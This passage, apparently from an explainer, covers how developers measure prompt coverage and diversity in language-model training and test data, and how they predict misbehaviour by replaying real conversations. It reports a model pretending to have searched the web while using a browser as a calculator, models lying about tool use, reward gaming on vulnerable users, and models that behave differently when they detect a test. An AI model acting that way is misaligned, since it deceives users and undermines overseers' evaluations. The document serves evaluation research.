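The estimate also depends heavily on how finely the developer divides prompts into types. If "asks for medical advice" is a single type, the unseen share may be close to zero. If the developer also separates prompts by illness, age and tone, most types will appear only once and the estimate will approach 100%. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) divided the same 1,533 motion-sensor recordings into 14 types and then into 78, and the finer division raised the share that was poorly covered. They count a type as poorly covered if it appears fewer than a chosen number of times, which is more useful to a developer than checking only whether it appears at all.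 With very fine types and a minimum of five examples, about 95% of use was poorly covered, both for wearable sensors and for a set of 275 hospital admissions. They did not test the method on prompts.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that counting paraphrases as separate types inflates the estimate. Paraphrases can also make it too low. If a developer writes three versions of every training prompt and counts them as one type, no type appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero however narrow the prompts are.

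A Good–Turing estimate applies only to further prompts from the same source as the sample. If a company's staff wrote the training prompts, a low estimate means the staff would seldom come up with a new type, but users might still send new types often. To compare training with use, the developer can sort a random sample of user prompts into the same types and count how many belong to types absent from training.

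### Distances and diversity scores

Sorting prompts by hand is slow, so developers often use embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, so the distance between two lists is a rough measure of how different the texts are. Several common measures use these distances:

- **Nearest-neighbour distance** is the average distance from each prompt to the closest other one. Near-duplicates lower it.
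- **Facility location** adds up the distance from each prompt in a reference collection to the closest prompt in the dataset. With user prompts as the reference, the largest distances point to requests unlike anything in training.
- **Cluster entropy** measures how evenly a dataset is spread over groups of similar prompts. It equals −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share.
- **The Vendi score** is an effective number of distinct prompts.

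To find the Vendi score, a developer makes a table of the similarity between every pair of prompts, divides it by the number of prompts and computes its eigenvalues λ, which add up to one. *Predict Training Data Quality via Its Geometry in Metric Space* (2025) gives the formula as

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

A hundred identical prompts score 1, and a hundred prompts with nothing in common score 100. Two prompts with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a score of about 1.4. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses the same score for the variety of a model's answers to one prompt, so the score can also help measure response coverage.

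Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, tested whether such scores predict how well a model performs after training. They used various selection methods to build 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each from the same three collections, and fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each. GPT-4 judged the models' answers on two chat benchmarks. The researchers repeated the test on Qwen-2.5-7B with 25 datasets. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with performance, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

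| Diversity score | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

NovelSum, the researchers' own score, adds up the distances between examples, giving more weight to close neighbours. It also increases distances in subjects where examples are tightly clustered, such as mathematics and code, because a model can still learn different things from similar examples there. The researchers designed NovelSum after studying where the other scores failed on the LLaMA datasets, so the 0.90 for Qwen is probably a fairer figure than the one for LLaMA.

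Most of these scores are useful for spotting very repetitive data. Datasets with only 100 distinct examples produced the worst LLaMA models and had by far the lowest Vendi scores. The scores are less reliable for choosing between reasonable datasets. Two selection methods produced equally good LLaMA models, although one method's datasets had a Vendi score about 50% higher.

The experiment did not measure gaming, so a model that had learned to please GPT-4 without giving better answers would have counted as a success. The researchers also removed examples shorter than 256 tokens, which would exclude brief answers to short factual questions. Such examples could correct a preference for padding. Their embeddings covered only the first 256 tokens of each example, so a cue later in a long prompt would not have affected any of the scores.

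Embeddings can also miss a cue near the start of a prompt. The two versions of the restaurant owner's prompt differed in only two lines about his character, so their embeddings would probably be close together. A developer who measured coverage by embedding distance would count one version as covering the other, even though the model advised the owner responsibly in one case and harmfully in the other.

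### Combinations of features

Developers can look for such cues directly by listing each prompt's features, such as whether it is formal, contains code or includes notes about the user. Twenty yes-or-no features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, far too many to cover, but the features form only 190 pairs. Each pair has four possible settings, for a total of 760, and each prompt covers 190 of them. If a separate fair coin flip decided each feature, 30 prompts would have at least an 86% chance of covering all 760.

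Features in real prompts tend to occur together, so developers need to find the missing combinations and write prompts that contain them. They should also treat the desired response as a feature.

Suppose a dataset has 400 prompts, 100 each on history, medicine, law and cooking. Each prompt states a claim and asks whether it is right. Half of the prompts are formal and half are casual. Half of the claims are false, so the model should correct the user, and half are true, so it should agree. In one version of the dataset, every formal prompt makes a false claim and every casual prompt makes a true one. In the other version, true and false claims are equally common in formal and casual prompts.

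| Version | Formal, correct the user | Formal, agree | Casual, correct the user | Casual, agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a shortcut | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Balanced | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All four topics are equally common in every group. A model trained on the first version could get every answer right from the formality alone, without checking any claims, and most of the measures would not detect this.

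| Measure | With a shortcut | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Topics covered | 4 | 4 |
| Good–Turing estimate, with types defined by topic, formality and response | 0% | 0% |
| Vendi score, if similarity depends only on topic | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Vendi score, if topic, formality and response count equally | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Combinations of formality and response present | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The Good–Turing estimate is zero for both versions, even with the right features, because every type that is present appears at least 25 times. The second Vendi score falls, but it doesn't show what is wrong, and with eight topics instead of four, the version with the shortcut would score 5.3, higher than the balanced one. A developer who used the score as a target could therefore raise it by adding topics without removing the shortcut. Nearest-neighbour distance wouldn't help much either, because a user's true, formal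 claim about medicine would be close to the false, formal ones in the training data.

Counting pairs of features finds this shortcut, but it can miss one that depends on three features. Suppose the model should correct the user on formal medical prompts and casual legal ones, and agree on formal legal prompts and casual medical ones. Every pair of feature values appears, yet topic and formality together determine the response. Checking every set of three among 20 features means covering 9,120 combinations of values, compared with 760 for pairs.

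A language model can list the features of each prompt and answer in a real dataset, as it does in TURF. Murray and colleagues point to other researchers who search the data for correlations before any failure has appeared. The main difficulty is the number of pairs to check. TURF's 25,000 groups of prompt features make more than 300 million, many of which would look suspicious by chance. Checking each group against ten important behaviours, such as refusing or contradicting the user, would take only 250,000 comparisons.

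### Replaying real conversations

A company with an existing product can avoid most of these choices by testing a new model on what people actually send. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for this. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the following steps:

1. Choose random user messages from recent conversations with an earlier model, and keep everything that came before them.
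2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use automated graders to count known kinds of misbehaviour, and search the replies for new kinds.
4. Record the predicted rates, then compare them with the real rates after release.

When coverage is measured by replaying conversations, it depends on having enough of them and on graders that recognise the failures. Researchers tested this method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models and compared it with test prompts that OpenAI had selected because they caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 comparable cases where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replaying conversations predicted the direction 12 times and the selected prompts 7 times. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall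 than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model, mainly because many of the rates had hardly changed.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a form of gaming. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if they had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. They report that a test environment that perfectly matched the real one would have reduced this error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5, so the choice of conversations was not the main cause. A developer can therefore have representative prompts and still badly underestimate gaming if the test's tools or settings differ from the real ones.

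This problem is harder with agents, which may change files or contact outside services. The researchers had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions, giving it the original conversation, the code and records of past tool results. When a second model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to guessing. When the imitating model didn't have the extra information, the second model chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

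Very rare failures are still hard to detect. A sample of 1 million conversations has a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues suggest sampling suspicious conversations more heavily, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. OpenAI separately found that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. But a search based on mood would miss conversations in which users are pleased with bad advice, as the gameable users in the therapy experiment were.

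Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried using about 100,000 conversations from WildChat instead, a public dataset volunteers contributed to in 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were wrong by a factor of about three on average. For six kinds of misbehaviour that they linked to agents and tools, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so they offered little evidence about long tasks.

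### When a prompt looks like a test

Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely mistake them for tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to decide whether conversations came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of traditional tests.

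A prompt that looks like a test can itself give the model a cue. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of automated audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

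To find out whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the developer needs prompts that don't look like tests. Adding topics won't reveal the problem if the prompts still look like tests.

### The prompts that raters saw

Testing on real conversations shows how the policy behaves, but not whether the supervisor learned from similar prompts. To check that, a developer has to compare users' prompts with the prompts on which raters judged answers.

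Outsiders can seldom measure prompt coverage. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets of human preferences are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections, one of which appeared in the reward model tests described earlier.

Cost is one reason. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, and says that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. A team that downloads a reward model may not know which prompts were used to train it. But the team can still collect pairs of answers to its own users' prompts, have people with time to check the facts judge which answer is better, and compare their judgments with the reward model's scores.

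### A practical procedure

These measures work best together, because each one finds gaps that others miss. A developer could combine them as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent user prompts, including any system prompts, user notes and tool results that come with them. Use 3/p to set the sample size, where p is the share of the rarest group that matters.
2. Sort the prompts into types, once coarsely and once finely, and calculate the Good–Turing estimate for each version. If the coarse estimate is high, collect more.
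3. Compare the sample separately with the prompts the supervisor learned from and the prompts the policy trains on. Read the user prompts that are farthest from each set.
4. List the features of the training prompts together with the wanted responses. Where a feature always goes with one response, add examples that separate them, and make sure the supervisor scores those examples correctly.
5. Divide the test prompts into groups before training. Include rare groups, prompts unlike the training data, and matched questions with and without suspected cues.
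6. Score every group with both the proxy and a gold measure, before training and at several points during it.
7. After release, compare the results with real use and add any new types of prompt to the next test.

The gold measure should not share the supervisor's errors. Depending on the task, it could be a true answer, a hidden test that the model can't alter or a careful human check. Because these take a lot of effort, a developer can use easier warning signs to decide what to check first, such as a bend in the power-law curve during distillation or suspiciously high reward on new prompts.

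Averages can hide the groups that matter most. In this invented example, all scores are out of 100.

| Group | Share of use | Proxy before | Proxy after | Gold before | Gold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | 90% | 60 | 72 | 70 | 78 |
| Short factual questions | 8% | 62 | 70 | 75 | 77 |
| Users whose notes describe them as dependent | 2% | 60 | 85 | 70 | 40 |
| Weighted average | 100% | 60 | 72 | 70 | 77 |

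In the third group, the proxy score rises by 25 points while the gold score falls by 30, which is strong evidence of gaming. A developer who looked only at the last row would miss this and release the model, because both averages improve.

A random test of 1,000 prompts would include only about 20 from that group. If the gold score is the percentage of acceptable answers, the group's score would have a standard error of about 11 points with 20 prompts and about 2.5 points with 400. The developer can test 400 prompts from every group and weight the results by each group's share of use to get the overall average.

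With 40 groups and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about two groups will appear to have changed by chance even if none has. The developer should therefore use new prompts to retest any group that seems to have got worse. If a group has no failures in 300 prompts, its failure rate is probably below 1%, but it may not be zero.
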